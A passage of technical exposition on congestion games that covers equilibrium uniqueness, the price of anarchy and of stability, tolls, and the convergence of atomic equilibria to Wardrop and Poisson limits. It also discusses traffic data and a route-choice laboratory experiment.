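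Milchtaich proved that equilibrium costs are unique for all strictly increasing cost functions if and only if the network is nearly parallel or is a chain of nearly parallel networks. The network with the village is one of four minimal networks on which uniqueness can fail. Another has two direct roads and a third route in two parts, one of which offers a choice of roads. In an example on that network, the average cost is 2.10 in one equilibrium and 2.22 in another, and some travellers prefer the second.

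Without strictly rising costs, uniqueness can fail even on two parallel roads. If some travellers don't mind crowding at all, they may divide in any way between equally good roads, and each division leaves a different amount of crowding for everyone else. Parallel roads also don't guarantee uniqueness for finitely many players with different cost functions. For example, the three players with favourite resources X, Y and Z had one equilibrium in which each had a cost of 0 and another in which each had a cost of 2.

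### The price of anarchy in a continuum

The price of anarchy of a game is the ratio of the social cost of its worst equilibrium to the lowest possible social cost. For a class of games, it is the largest such ratio in the class. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is exactly 4/3 for games with a continuum of players and costs of the form ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) gives a shorter proof that starts from the variational inequality.

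Let x be the equilibrium loads, y the loads in any other division, and C the social cost. The variational inequality says that, with costs fixed at their equilibrium levels, moving the traffic to y can't lower the total:

C(x) ≤ Σ_k (a_k x_k + b_k) · y_k.

The right-hand side contains the products x_k · y_k. Since (y_k − x_k/2)² can't be negative,

x_k · y_k ≤ y_k² + x_k²/4.

Substituting this gives

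C(x) ≤ Σ_k (a_k y_k² + b_k y_k) + ¼ Σ_k a_k x_k² ≤ C(y) + ¼ C(x).

So ¾ C(x) ≤ C(y), and the equilibrium costs at most 4/3 times as much as any other division.

Pigou's roads reach this bound. The social cost is 1 in equilibrium and 3/4 if the traffic divides equally. The load on the narrow road is x = 1 in equilibrium and y = 1/2 under the equal split, so y − x/2 = 0 and the inequality for the product holds with equality.

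In their original proof, Roughgarden and Tardos build up the best division of traffic in two steps. Halving the traffic on every route of an equilibrium gives the lowest social cost for sending half the traffic, and this is at least a quarter of the equilibrium's social cost. Adding the other half of the traffic raises the social cost by at least half of the equilibrium's. On Pigou's roads, these two amounts are 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 3/4.

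A network that Dietrich Braess described in 1968 also reaches 4/3. Two routes each have one road with cost x and one with cost 1, in opposite orders. With one unit of traffic, half takes each route at a cost of 1.5. A new road with cost 0 then lets travellers use both roads with cost x and neither of the others. Everyone takes this new route, and the cost to each rises to 2. The old division of traffic is still possible, so the bound of 4/3 also limits the harm that a new road can do when costs have the form ax + b.

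If every resource's cost is proportional to its load, the price of anarchy with a continuum of players is 1. The integral of a·t from 0 to x is ax²/2, so Φ is half the social cost, and an equilibrium minimizes both.

Steeper cost functions make the ratio larger. If the narrow road costs x^4 instead of x, the equilibrium costs about 2.15 times the minimum, and the ratio grows without limit as the power rises. But Roughgarden and Tardos showed that, for all continuous costs that never fall with load, the equilibrium costs no more than the best division of twice as much traffic.

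### The price of anarchy with whole players

When players have equal weight and cannot split their demand, and costs have the form ax + b, the price of anarchy is 5/2. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved this in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (2005), and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved it independently in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (2005).

The proof by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias is easiest to follow when each resource's cost equals its load. Let x be the loads in a pure equilibrium and y the loads in the cheapest combination. A player who switched alone to their strategy in the cheapest combination would pay at most x_k + 1 on each resource k in it. In equilibrium, the player's current cost is no higher than this. Resource k appears in y_k of these strategies, so adding up the inequalities for all players gives

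C(x) ≤ Σ_k y_k (x_k + 1).

This is the variational inequality with an extra "+ 1" for the player's own effect on the load. The next step uses an inequality that holds for all whole numbers x and y from 0 upwards:

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

We can check the inequality by multiplying it by 3 and moving everything to one side, which gives x² − 3xy + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0. For y = 0, the left-hand side is x². For y = 1, it is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers. For larger y, it is at least 11y²/4 − 3y, which is positive.

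Since the social cost is now the sum of the squared loads,

C(x) ≤ (5/3) C(y) + (1/3) C(x),

and so C(x) ≤ (5/2) C(y). The same steps work for costs ax + b, because the constant terms add b_k · y_k to the right-hand side, which is less than the 5/3 of that amount that the bound allows.

The price of anarchy is slightly higher when players can have unequal weights. Awerbuch and colleagues show that it is then (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618, if the social cost counts each player's cost in proportion to the player's weight.

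In *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria of linear congestion games* (2005), Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that the bound of 5/2 for equal players also holds for mixed equilibria and for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a combination of choices at random and tells each player their part. For example, two drivers might let one coin toss assign them to different roads.

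### Three players who can pay 2 or 5

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also constructed a game that reaches 5/2. It has three players and six resources, h1, h2, h3, g1, g2 and g3, and each resource's cost is its load. Every player has a short strategy and a long one:

| | Short strategy | Long strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | h1, g1 | g2, h3, h2 |
| **Player 2** | h2, g2 | g3, h1, h3 |
| **Player 3** | h3, g3 | g1, h2, h1 |

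If all three players use their short strategies, each resource has one user and each player's cost is 2. A player who switched to the long strategy would share all three of its resources and have a cost of 6, so this is an equilibrium.

If all three use their long strategies, each h has two users and each g has one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If player 1 switched to the short strategy, it would share h1 with players 2 and 3 and g1 with player 3, and its cost would be 3 + 2 = 5. Switching would not lower its cost, so this is an equilibrium too, and its social cost is 15 rather than 6.

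In the non-atomic version, a continuum of travellers of total mass 1 replaces each player and has the same two strategies. If everyone uses the long strategies, the loads are still 2 on each h and 1 on each g, and everyone's cost is still 5. But a single traveller's switch to the short strategy doesn't add to either load, so it now reduces that traveller's cost to 2 + 1 = 3, and the bad equilibrium no longer exists.

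No other bad equilibrium replaces it. Suppose a share z of each type uses the long strategy. Each h then has a load of 1 + z and each g has a load of 1, so the short strategy has a cost of 2 + z and the long one has a cost of 3 + 2z. The short strategy's cost is lower for every z, so z = 0 is an equilibrium. The uniqueness result rules out equilibria with other costs, even when the three types behave differently. Everyone therefore has a cost of 2 in equilibrium, which is also the lowest possible average because all costs are proportional to load.

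If three splittable players all use only their short strategies, each has a marginal cost of 4 on the short strategy, because extra traffic there also delays the player's own traffic, but only 3 on the long strategy. In equilibrium, each player therefore sends a sixth of their traffic along the long strategy, and the average cost is about 2.36. The players use one another's resources to relieve their own, so they do worse than the continuum but much better than the bad equilibrium of players who cannot split their traffic.

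### How stable the worst equilibria are

In the bad equilibrium of this game, every player is indifferent between the two strategies, and a single switch is enough to lead the players to the good equilibrium. If player 3 switches to the short strategy, player 1 can then reduce their cost from 5 to 3 by switching too. This leaves player 2 with a cost of 6, which player 2 can reduce to 2 by also switching.

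Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any game that attains the largest ratio for its class, every player is indifferent between their strategy in the worst equilibrium and their strategy in the lowest-cost combination.

A small change to the game removes the indifference without improving the outcome much. If each g costs 1.1 times its load, each player's cost is 5.1 in the bad equilibrium and would rise to 5.2 if that player switched alone. Each player's cost in the good equilibrium is 2.1, so the ratio is still about 2.43.

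Hill and colleagues measure players' reluctance to switch by a stability margin, S. It is the total increase in cost if each player, one at a time, tried their strategy from the cheapest combination, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. For costs of the form ax + b, including S in the proof of 5/2 gives

C(x) ≤ 5/(2 + 3S) × C(y).

In the changed game, S = 0.3/15.3, or about 0.02, and the bound is again about 2.43. If S were 1, the bound would be 1. Very bad equilibria with whole players can therefore be strict, but players can't have strong reasons to stay in them. Hill and colleagues also give a method for computing such bounds with other cost functions and with tolls, which sometimes improves on the earlier bounds.

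The price of anarchy reaches 5/2 only with three or more players; with two, it is 2. If all N players have the same strategies available, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that it is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is 1.6 for two players, about 2.29 for ten, and approaches 5/2 as N grows. They left open whether this value can be reached in road networks where everyone makes the same trip, and Correa, de Jong and colleagues later showed that it can.

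The gap between the two models widens as cost functions get steeper. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, summarize the known results for polynomials of degree d. The price of anarchy grows in proportion to d/ln d in a continuum, but with finitely many players it grows like a multiple of d/ln d, raised to the power d + 1. The guarantee about twice as much traffic also has no counterpart with finitely many players. As Awerbuch and colleagues point out, no fixed multiple of the traffic would be enough for all polynomials.

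### The best equilibrium

The price of stability is the social cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. It is the more relevant measure if somebody can recommend an equilibrium to the players, who then have no reason to leave it.

With a continuum of players and common costs that never fall with load, all equilibria have the same social cost, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy. For costs of the form ax + b, both are 4/3. With finitely many players, the two can differ widely. In the three-player game, the best equilibrium has the lowest social cost of any combination of choices, so the price of stability is 1, while the price of anarchy is 5/2.

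With finitely many players, the best equilibrium isn't always this good. Suppose two drivers use Pigou's roads, and the wide road costs 2.01 instead of 2. If one driver is on each road, the driver on the wide road can lower their cost to 2 by switching. The only equilibrium has both drivers on the narrow road, with a social cost of 4, compared with 3.01 when they take different roads.

It is hard to calculate the best equilibrium directly, but Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found a way around this. The combination x that minimizes Rosenthal's potential is an equilibrium, so the best equilibrium costs no more than x does. If each resource's cost equals its load, the resource contributes x_k(x_k + 1)/2 to Φ. Since Φ(x) ≤ Φ(y) for the cheapest combination y,

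Σ_k (x_k² + x_k) ≤ Σ_k (y_k² + y_k).

Adding this to the equilibrium inequality C(x) ≤ Σ_k y_k(x_k + 1) gives

2C(x) ≤ Σ_k (x_k y_k + y_k² + 2y_k − x_k).

For whole numbers, xy + 2y − x is at most x²/8 + 2y². The right-hand side is therefore at most C(x)/8 + 3C(y), so C(x) ≤ 1.6 × C(y).

They also constructed games in which each player has one strategy that is best whatever the others do, and in which the ratio approaches 1 + √3/3, or about 1.577, as the number of players grows. Later work closed the gap, and 1.577 is the exact value. These are the results for costs ax + b:

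| | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuum** | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| **Equal whole players** | 1.577 | 2.5 |

In the worst case, then, even a planner who can choose the equilibrium has a weaker guarantee with whole players than with a continuum.

Strict capacities can also make the two measures differ when there is a continuum of players. Correa and colleagues define an equilibrium on such a network as a division of traffic in which no player has a lower-cost route with room on every road. An example is Braess's network with the zero-cost road included, each road of cost x limited to half the traffic, and a direct road of large constant cost M added.

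If half the traffic takes each of the two original routes, everyone has a cost of 1.5. This division is optimal and is also an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, half the traffic uses both roads with cost x, joined by the free road, at a total cost of 1. This fills both roads, and every route except the direct road includes at least one of them, so the rest of the traffic must take the direct road at cost M. The average cost is then (M + 1)/2. If M = 100, this is 50.5, about 34 times the minimum. The price of anarchy is unbounded because M can be as large as we like, but Correa and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium costs at most 4/3 times the minimum when costs have the form ax + b.

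### Players who may stay at home

In *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019) connect the values for the two models. In their model, each player chooses a strategy in advance but takes part only with probability p, independently of the others. A planner seeking the lowest-cost combination must also choose it before knowing who will take part. When p = 1, this is Rosenthal's model.

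The following are the largest possible ratios for each p, however many players there are:

| Probability of taking part | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **above 0, up to 0.25** | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| **0.3** | 1.361 | 1.392 |
| **0.5** | 1.447 | 1.667 |
| **0.75** | 1.522 | 2.071 |
| **1** | 1.577 | 2.5 |

The value of 4/3 for small p arises even when every cost is proportional to load. Suppose n players choose a road whose cost equals its load. A player who does travel expects p(n − 1) others there, and so a cost of

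1 + p(n − 1) = pn + (1 − p).

The expected load on the road is pn, so players face a cost that rises with the expected load and includes a constant, 1 − p. Costs of this form can reproduce Pigou's example. Uncertainty about who will travel therefore removes the difference between the best and worst guarantees when p is at most 1/4, but it doesn't make the equilibrium efficient.

### Tolls and deliberate jumps in cost

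Tolls can remove all the inefficiency in a continuum with costs ax + b. If each traveller pays a toll equal to the delay they cause others, which is x · c′(x) on a road with load x, the best division of traffic becomes an equilibrium. On Pigou's narrow road, the toll is x. The cost including the toll is 2x, which equals the wide road's cost of 1 when half the traffic is on each road. The social cost counts only the delays, so it falls to its minimum of 3/4.

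Paccagnan and Gairing (*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, 2021) proved that with finitely many players and costs ax + b, it is NP-hard to find a combination of choices whose social cost is guaranteed to be within any factor smaller than 2 of the minimum. They also designed efficiently computable tolls that lower the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a smaller factor, even if it controls every player directly.

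A coordination mechanism increases the costs of the resources, for example by slowing traffic, and the increases count towards the social cost. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* showed that on parallel roads, continuous increases can't lower the price of anarchy for a continuum of players, but increases with jumps can.

Christodoulou and colleagues use a traffic forecast to decide where to put the jumps. On Pigou's roads with a forecast of 1, one version of their mechanism leaves the narrow road's cost at x up to a load of 1/2 and raises it to 2x above that. An even split then has the minimum social cost of 3/4. This split doesn't meet Wardrop's condition, but they count it as an equilibrium because any small group that joined the narrow road would face a cost slightly above 1. Considering only moves by small groups is one of the remedies for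 roads with a fixed capacity.

The jump gives a tiny group the kind of influence a whole player has, and Christodoulou and colleagues note that it effectively turns the non-atomic game into an atomic one. It also brings back some of the atomic model's disadvantages. With costs ax + b, this version of the mechanism has an equilibrium with the minimum social cost if the forecast is exactly right. If the forecast is wrong, the worst equilibrium's social cost is guaranteed only to be at most 4 times the minimum, compared with 4/3 times without the mechanism.

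Small forecast errors can matter too. When travellers make different trips, no mechanism that achieves the minimum for a correct forecast can guarantee a ratio that approaches 1 as the error shrinks to zero. Christodoulou and colleagues avoided this problem for networks on which everyone makes the same trip.

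## Whether many small players behave like a continuum

Rosenthal asked in what sense the continuous model is a good approximation when real travellers are indivisible. On a fixed network with continuous costs, the approximation becomes exact as each player's contribution to the load shrinks to zero. Having many players is not enough, because one player among thousands can still be the only user of some road.

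### Six travellers and one shared road

In Rosenthal's example, six travellers start at the same place and go to six different destinations. Each has a direct road that none of the others can use, which costs 40 times the square of its load. Each can instead take a shared road, which costs 7 plus its load, and then continue to their destination at no further cost.

In the continuous model, each traveller sends half a unit along each route. A direct road costs 40 × (1/2)² = 10, and the shared road, with a load of 3, costs 7 + 3 = 10. But a whole traveller on a direct road has a cost of 40, while the shared road never costs more than 7 + 6 = 13, so all six take the shared road in the only equilibrium for whole travellers. The continuous model predicts half the actual load on that road. Rounding its solution to whole travellers doesn't help, because if three travellers took their direct roads,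 each would have a cost of 40 and could reduce it to 11 by switching.

Now replace each traveller with two players of size 1/2, with the same direct road available to both. If one player from each pair takes the direct road, the shared road has a load of 3 and everybody's cost is 10. Leaving a direct road would raise a player's cost to 10.5, and joining one would raise it to 40, so this is an equilibrium.

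Every pure equilibrium has this load. Two players are never both on the same direct road, because each could reduce their cost from 40 to at most 13 by switching to the shared road. At least one player from each pair therefore takes the shared road. If both players from some pair took it, its load would be more than 3 and its cost more than 10, so one of them would do better by switching to their empty direct road at a cost of 10.

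The exact match with the continuous model is partly luck, since two equal players can divide evenly between two routes but three cannot. The table shows the load on the shared road when several equal players replace each traveller. In the last column, the players can divide their own traffic between the two routes (they are "splittable").

| Players per original traveller | Load with whole players | Load with splittable players |
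|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.22 |
| 11 | 3.27 | 3.21 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.03 |

When each traveller is divided into m indivisible players, the load is 3 if m is even and 3 + 3/m if m is odd. The load approaches the continuous solution of 3 as m grows, but dividing the players further can move it away from 3 for a while. For example, the load is 3 when m = 2 and 4 when m = 3.

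### Rosenthal's sum becomes an integral

The potentials of the two models also approach each other. Suppose m players of size 1/m replace each traveller, while each road's cost remains the same function of its load. If the players on a road with load x arrive one at a time, they bring its load to 1/m, then 2/m, and so on up to x. Multiplying each player's cost on arrival by the player's size gives the road's contribution to the potential:

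(1/m) × [c(1/m) + c(2/m) + … + c(x)].

This is a Riemann sum, the total area of bars of width 1/m whose heights follow the graph of c. If c is continuous, the sum tends to the integral of c from 0 to x as m grows. On a road whose cost equals its load, replacing each of five drivers with ten players lowers the road's contribution from 15 to 12.75, close to the integral, which is 12.5.

If costs never fall as load rises, the sum exceeds the integral by at most (c(x) − c(0))/m. For large m, the two potentials are close for every division of the traffic, so a division that minimizes the sum nearly minimizes the integral. The Wardrop equilibria are the divisions that minimize the integral, so the atomic equilibria that minimize Rosenthal's sum approach Wardrop equilibria as m grows.

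This argument doesn't cover atomic equilibria that fail to minimize the sum, such as the worse equilibrium in Rosenthal's six-road network. There, player 2's cost is 2 on road 2 and would be 4 after joining player 1 on road 1. If we split each player into halves, a half that moved would have a cost of 1.5² = 2.25, so the equilibrium remains. With thirds, the cost after moving is (4/3)² ≈ 1.78, which is less than 2, so the equilibrium disappears. A general theorem has to show that such equilibria always disappear or approach a Wardrop equilibrium.

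### Splittable players and copies of whole players

Haurie and Marcotte were the first to prove a result of this kind, in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*. In their model, each player can split its flow among several routes, and the amount of travel depends on its cost. They replaced the player for each trip with n identical smaller players and showed that the equilibrium flows tend to a Wardrop equilibrium as n grows.

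As splittable players become smaller, each has less of their own traffic on a road to delay, so the extra term in their marginal cost shrinks to zero, leaving Wardrop's comparison of current costs. In the six-traveller example, a single splittable player bears all the delay on their direct road, so they send less than half of their traffic along it. This is why the last column of the table starts above 3.

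Milchtaich studied games in which each player puts all their weight on one resource and may have their own cost function. He proved that if we replace each player with m copies, each with 1/m of the original weight, the equilibria generically converge to a single equilibrium as m grows. "Generically" means that exceptions require special coincidences among the payoffs.

In Milchtaich's game with three players and three resources, an extra equilibrium disappears when each player is split into enough small copies. In equilibrium, either all three players use their favourite resources, at a cost of 0 each, or all three use their second choices, at a cost of 2 each. Suppose a favourite's cost rises linearly from 0 at a load of 1 to 6 at a load of 2. If everyone is on their second choice, a copy of size 1/m that moves to its favourite has a cost of 6/m. With up to three copies per player, this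 is at least 2, so no copy gains by moving. With four copies it is 1.5, so a copy does gain, and only the equilibrium with favourites remains.

### When costs converge along with the potential

Sandholm studied the convergence of potentials in general, for identical players whose payoffs depend only on how many of them choose each strategy. With N players, the potential is typically of order N, so Sandholm divided it by N before comparing it with the continuum potential.

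It isn't enough for the values of these scaled potentials to converge. Suppose N players choose between two roads, and the unscaled potential includes a term that equals 1 when an odd number of players are on the left-hand road and 0 otherwise. After division by N, this term is at most 1/N, so it vanishes in the limit. But for every N, the term contributes +1 or −1 to the change in a player's cost when that player switches roads.

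Sandholm's condition rules this out. It requires that the difference between the scaled potential and its limit change, between any two divisions of the population, by at most K_N times the distance between them, where K_N tends to zero. The players' costs then converge to the rates of change of the limiting potential. Rosenthal's sum meets the condition when costs are continuous, because an extra player changes the scaled sum and the integral by almost the same amount.

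The theorem links the two kinds of potential game but doesn't establish whether their equilibria converge. It also doesn't apply to games whose players have unequal weights, and such games may have no potential.

### Every equilibrium, with players of unequal size

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, proved convergence for whole players of unequal weight and for every mixed equilibrium. The resources, the available strategies and the cost functions stay fixed, and the costs are continuous and never fall as load rises. In the sequence of games they consider:

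- the number of players grows without limit;
- the weight of the heaviest player tends to zero;
- the total weight of each type of traveller tends to a fixed amount.

Whichever mixed equilibrium is chosen in each game of the sequence, the expected loads approach the Wardrop equilibria of the continuum game with the same cost functions and the limiting amounts of traffic. The random variation in the loads disappears. If costs strictly increase with load, the continuum game has unique equilibrium loads, and the loads in the finite games converge to them.

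The proof doesn't use a potential. Its first step shows that the players' lotteries average out. If player i has weight w_i and uses a road with probability p_i, the variance of the load on that road is

Σ_i w_i² × p_i(1 − p_i) ≤ ¼ × (heaviest weight) × (total weight),

which tends to zero. With 1,000 equal players and a total weight of 1, the standard deviation of the load is at most 0.016. If one player kept a tenth of the traffic however many others there were, that player's coin toss alone could produce a standard deviation of 0.05.

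The second step is to show that the effect of a player's own move vanishes in the limit. A player who joins a road raises its load by at most the heaviest weight, which tends to zero. Since costs are continuous, the expected cost of joining approaches the cost at the limiting load, and the condition for a Nash equilibrium becomes Wardrop's.

Because every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, the theorem also applies to weighted games that have no pure equilibrium. Even simple games can have many mixed equilibria. On two identical roads, some players may always go left, others always right, and the rest may randomize with probabilities that make the two expected costs equal. All these equilibria approach an even split.

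If costs are discontinuous, equilibria with many small players need not approach a Wardrop equilibrium. On the road whose cost jumps when it carries more than half the traffic, the equilibrium load is 1/2 for any even number of drivers of equal weight, but an even split is not a Wardrop equilibrium.

### How large the error can be

To bound the error for a given number of players, Cominetti and colleagues need stronger assumptions. The slope of every cost function must lie between two positive numbers, c′_min and c′_max, and must change by at most L for each unit of load. Let w be the heaviest player's weight, d the total traffic and κ the largest number of resources in any strategy. The root-mean-square difference between a road's load and its Wardrop load is then at most θ√w, where

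θ = √(d/4) + √(κd(2c′_max + Ld/4)/c′_min).

The first term comes from the players' lotteries, and the second from the shift in average loads.

For two identical roads whose costs equal their loads, with total traffic of 1, θ is 0.5 + √2, or about 1.91, so the bound is about 0.19 for 100 equal players and 0.019 for 10,000. When every player chooses a road by tossing a fair coin, the actual values are 0.05 and 0.005. Both the bound and the actual value fall to a tenth when the number of players grows a hundredfold.

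The bound becomes useless as c′_min approaches zero, and Cominetti and colleagues show that the actual error can become large too. In one version of their example, 2,650 drivers from one town and 2,703 from another are all going to the same city. Each town has its own bypass and access road to a shared bridge. The cost of each bypass or access road is 0.01 times its load, and the cost of the bridge equals its load.

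| Drivers on the bridge | Continuum | An equilibrium with whole drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **From the first town** | 0 | 25 |
| **From the second town** | 26.5 | 1 |

In the equilibrium with whole drivers, those from the first town have a cost of 26.25 on either route. Drivers on the second town's bypass have a cost of 27.02, and switching to the bridge would also cost them 27 + 0.02. A driver adds only 1 to the cost of the bridge, but the loads on the bypasses have to change by about a hundred vehicles to match that. The total load on the bridge is almost the same in both models, while the loads on the access roads differ by about 25 players, which is less than half a per cent of all the traffic.

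The convergence theorem applies to Pigou's roads, but the bound doesn't, because the wide road's cost has a slope of zero. Paccagnan and Gairing warn that convergence may require very many players, since θ depends on the network, the costs and the amount of traffic.

### Convergence of the price of anarchy

Under the assumptions of the convergence theorem, the expected social cost of every equilibrium tends to the equilibrium social cost in the continuum game, and the lowest possible social cost converges too. Cominetti and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy and the price of stability both tend to the single ratio for the continuum game.

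They illustrate this with Braess's network, including the free road. Suppose n players each have 1/n of the traffic. When n is even, the total travel time in the worst equilibrium is 4/3 of the minimum, the same ratio as in the continuum. In the best equilibrium, it equals the minimum with two players and is 1.21 times the minimum with four, 1.27 with ten and 1.33 with a hundred. With few players, the continuum is therefore accurate here for the worst equilibrium but not for the best one.

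The limit concerns a fixed network with ever smaller players, so it doesn't contradict the worst-case value of 5/2 for whole players. In the three-player game that reaches 5/2, the bad equilibrium disappears when two half-size players replace each player. A half-size player that switched to its short strategy would lower its cost from 5 to 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. The only pure equilibrium left is the one with the lowest social cost.

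### Many players who each still matter

A thousand separate copies of that three-player game form a single game with 3,000 players. If every copy is in its bad equilibrium, the social cost is still 5/2 times the minimum. Each player is a tiny part of the population but accounts for half or all of the load on every resource they use.

The convergence theorem doesn't apply to this sequence of games, because it requires the players' weights to tend to zero while the resources and their cost functions stay fixed. If every player keeps a weight of 1, the weights don't tend to zero. We could shrink the weights to keep the total traffic fixed, but the number of resources would still grow with each copy, and costs would rise ever more steeply with the rescaled load.

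This can happen even when the players aren't in separate groups. Suppose 6,000 travellers each have a direct road of their own, as in Rosenthal's example, and the shared road costs 7 plus a thousandth of its load. In the continuous model, half of every traveller again takes the direct road, so the load on the shared road is 3,000. But a whole traveller still faces a cost of 40 on the direct road and at most 13 on the shared road, so all 6,000 take the shared road. Each traveller has a negligible effect on the shared road but would be the entire load on their own direct road.

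Carmona makes a similar point about pure equilibria in general games. Suppose a large population divides into pairs who play matching pennies, with stakes of 1. If fewer than a quarter of the players randomize, then in some pair neither player does, and the loser of that pair could gain 2 by switching. So even with millions of players, whenever most of them use pure strategies, someone can gain more than 1/4 by switching.

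Carmona also gives a condition under which every sufficiently large game has an approximate equilibrium where almost everyone uses a pure strategy. Each player's payoff must depend only on their own choice and the distribution of the others' choices, and a small change in that distribution must have a small effect on payoffs, with the same limit on the effect for all players and all game sizes. Without a common limit, one could scale up the payoffs as the population grew, so that a player's shrinking influence still made a noticeable difference to their payoff.

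Paccagnan and Gairing note that a few vehicles can noticeably affect congestion where roads have little capacity, as in a city centre. In a continuum, tolls equal to the delay a traveller causes others make the equilibrium optimal. But if each player's influence doesn't vanish as the number of players grows, these tolls can give a worse price of anarchy than no tolls.

### Travellers who are rarely on the road

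A car takes up the same space however many drivers a city has, but the probability that a given driver is on a given road at a given time is often small. Cominetti and colleagues therefore study a second limit, for the model in which players may stay at home. Every player who takes part still adds one unit to the load. The number of potential players grows and each one's probability of taking part tends to zero, while the expected number of participants of each type tends to a fixed amount.

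Suppose 10,000 people might use a road, and each has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of being on it in a particular ten minutes. The expected load is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If there are ten times as many people, each with a tenth of the chance, the standard deviation is still about 3.2. The number of cars tends to a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k cars is

e^(−x) × x^k / k!

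when the average is x. Its variance is also x, so the load remains random in the limit.

A driver who takes part shares the road with a random number X of other drivers, where X has a Poisson distribution whose mean x is the road's average load. Counting the driver's own car, the load is 1 + X, so the expected cost of the road is the average of c(1 + X). This average is 1 + x if the cost equals the load, and x² + 3x + 1 if the cost is the square of the load.

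Cominetti and colleagues prove that the loads in any sequence of equilibria approach Poisson distributions whose means form a Wardrop equilibrium for these modified costs. The original costs must not grow too fast with load, but they can be polynomials of any degree. If no player takes part with a probability above 1 per cent, the probability of any event concerning a road's load differs by at most 0.01 from its probability under a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

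The price of anarchy converges here too, but to the ratio for the modified costs, which can differ from the original one. In Braess's network with the free road, a continuum with total traffic of 1 uses both of the roads that cost x. Suppose instead that each driver counts as one unit of traffic and travels with a small probability, so that one driver travels on average. Each of these roads then has an expected cost of 1 + x, where x is the expected traffic on it. The alternative road costs 1, which is never more, so nobody gains by using both. Half of the expected traffic takes each of the original routes, and the ratio is 1 instead of 4/3.

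The modification can also make an efficient equilibrium inefficient. Suppose the wide road in Pigou's example costs 2. In the ordinary continuum, everyone takes the narrow road at a cost of 1, which is optimal. With the modified cost of 1 + x, everyone still takes the narrow road, but the cost is now 2, which is 8/7 of the average cost of 1.75 under an even split.

This limit also connects traffic models with Poisson games, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1998 to study large elections, where nobody knows how many others will vote. Cominetti and colleagues show that the equilibria of a Poisson congestion game correspond exactly to the Wardrop equilibria of the continuum game with modified costs. A planner can therefore find the Poisson equilibria with the usual methods for continuous traffic.

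### Traffic counts from Dublin

To support the Poisson limit, Cominetti and colleagues present counts from one road segment in Dublin, taken over three consecutive ten-minute intervals between 7:00 and 7:30 on Thursday mornings in 2017 and 2018. For each interval, they compare a histogram of the counts with the Poisson distribution with the same average.

The traffic at a given time on a given weekday varied from week to week, which a model with one fixed load can't reproduce. Cominetti and colleagues cite other evidence that traffic counts approximately follow Poisson distributions, at least when congestion is moderate.

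The counts are much weaker evidence that drivers were in equilibrium. A Poisson distribution arises whenever many people independently have a small chance of passing, whether or not they have chosen their best route. The averages of the Poisson curves also come from the counts, so the comparison tests the shape of the distribution, not whether a model of route choice predicts the right average.

### Eighteen drivers and two hundred rounds

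In a laboratory, researchers can set how travel time depends on traffic, so they know the equilibrium. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran 12 sessions with 18 participants each, mostly law and economics students in Bonn. In each of 200 rounds, every participant chose between a main road and a side road. With n users, travel time was 6 + 2n units on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road. Participants earned more money for shorter travel times.

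In every pure equilibrium, 12 participants take the main road and 6 take the side road, and each participant's travel time is 30. A continuum of travellers would divide in the same proportions, so the average loads in this experiment can't distinguish between the two models. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each participant takes the main road with probability 0.682. In half of the sessions, participants learned only their own travel time after each round, and in the other half they learned the times on both roads.

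| | Average number on the side road | Standard deviation between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure equilibrium** | 6 | 0 |
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 5.72 | 1.98 |
| **Participants who saw only their own time** | 5.98 | 1.78 |
| **Participants who saw both times** | 6.06 | 1.67 |

The averages were very close to the pure equilibrium, but the number on the side road kept fluctuating until the end of every session. Selten and colleagues also reject the mixed equilibrium as an explanation, because it predicts too few people on the side road and 72 per cent more changes of road than they observed.

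Play never settled, possibly because there are 18,564 ways to choose which six people take the side road, and nothing in the game favours one choice over another. On average, between four and five participants changed roads each round. Seeing both travel times reduced the fluctuations only slightly. Participants who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

The participants also reacted differently to travel times. Selten and colleagues classify 44 per cent as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip. Another 14 per cent tended to do the opposite, perhaps because they expected others to leave a crowded road. The rest had no strong tendency either way.

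The fluctuations increased the average travel time. If 6 + δ people take the side road, the total travel time is 540 − 6δ + 5δ². Positive and negative values of δ cancel out in the linear term but not in the squared term, so fluctuations of the observed size add about 2.5 to 3 per cent to the total. An equilibrium model can therefore predict the average load almost perfectly and still underestimate the average travel time.

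If people chose independently with fixed probabilities, such fluctuations would be negligible in a large population. The standard deviation was about 9 per cent of the traffic with 18 people and would be about 0.3 per cent with 18,000. But drivers who react to the same slow morning may all change roads together, and those movements don't average out, however many drivers there are.
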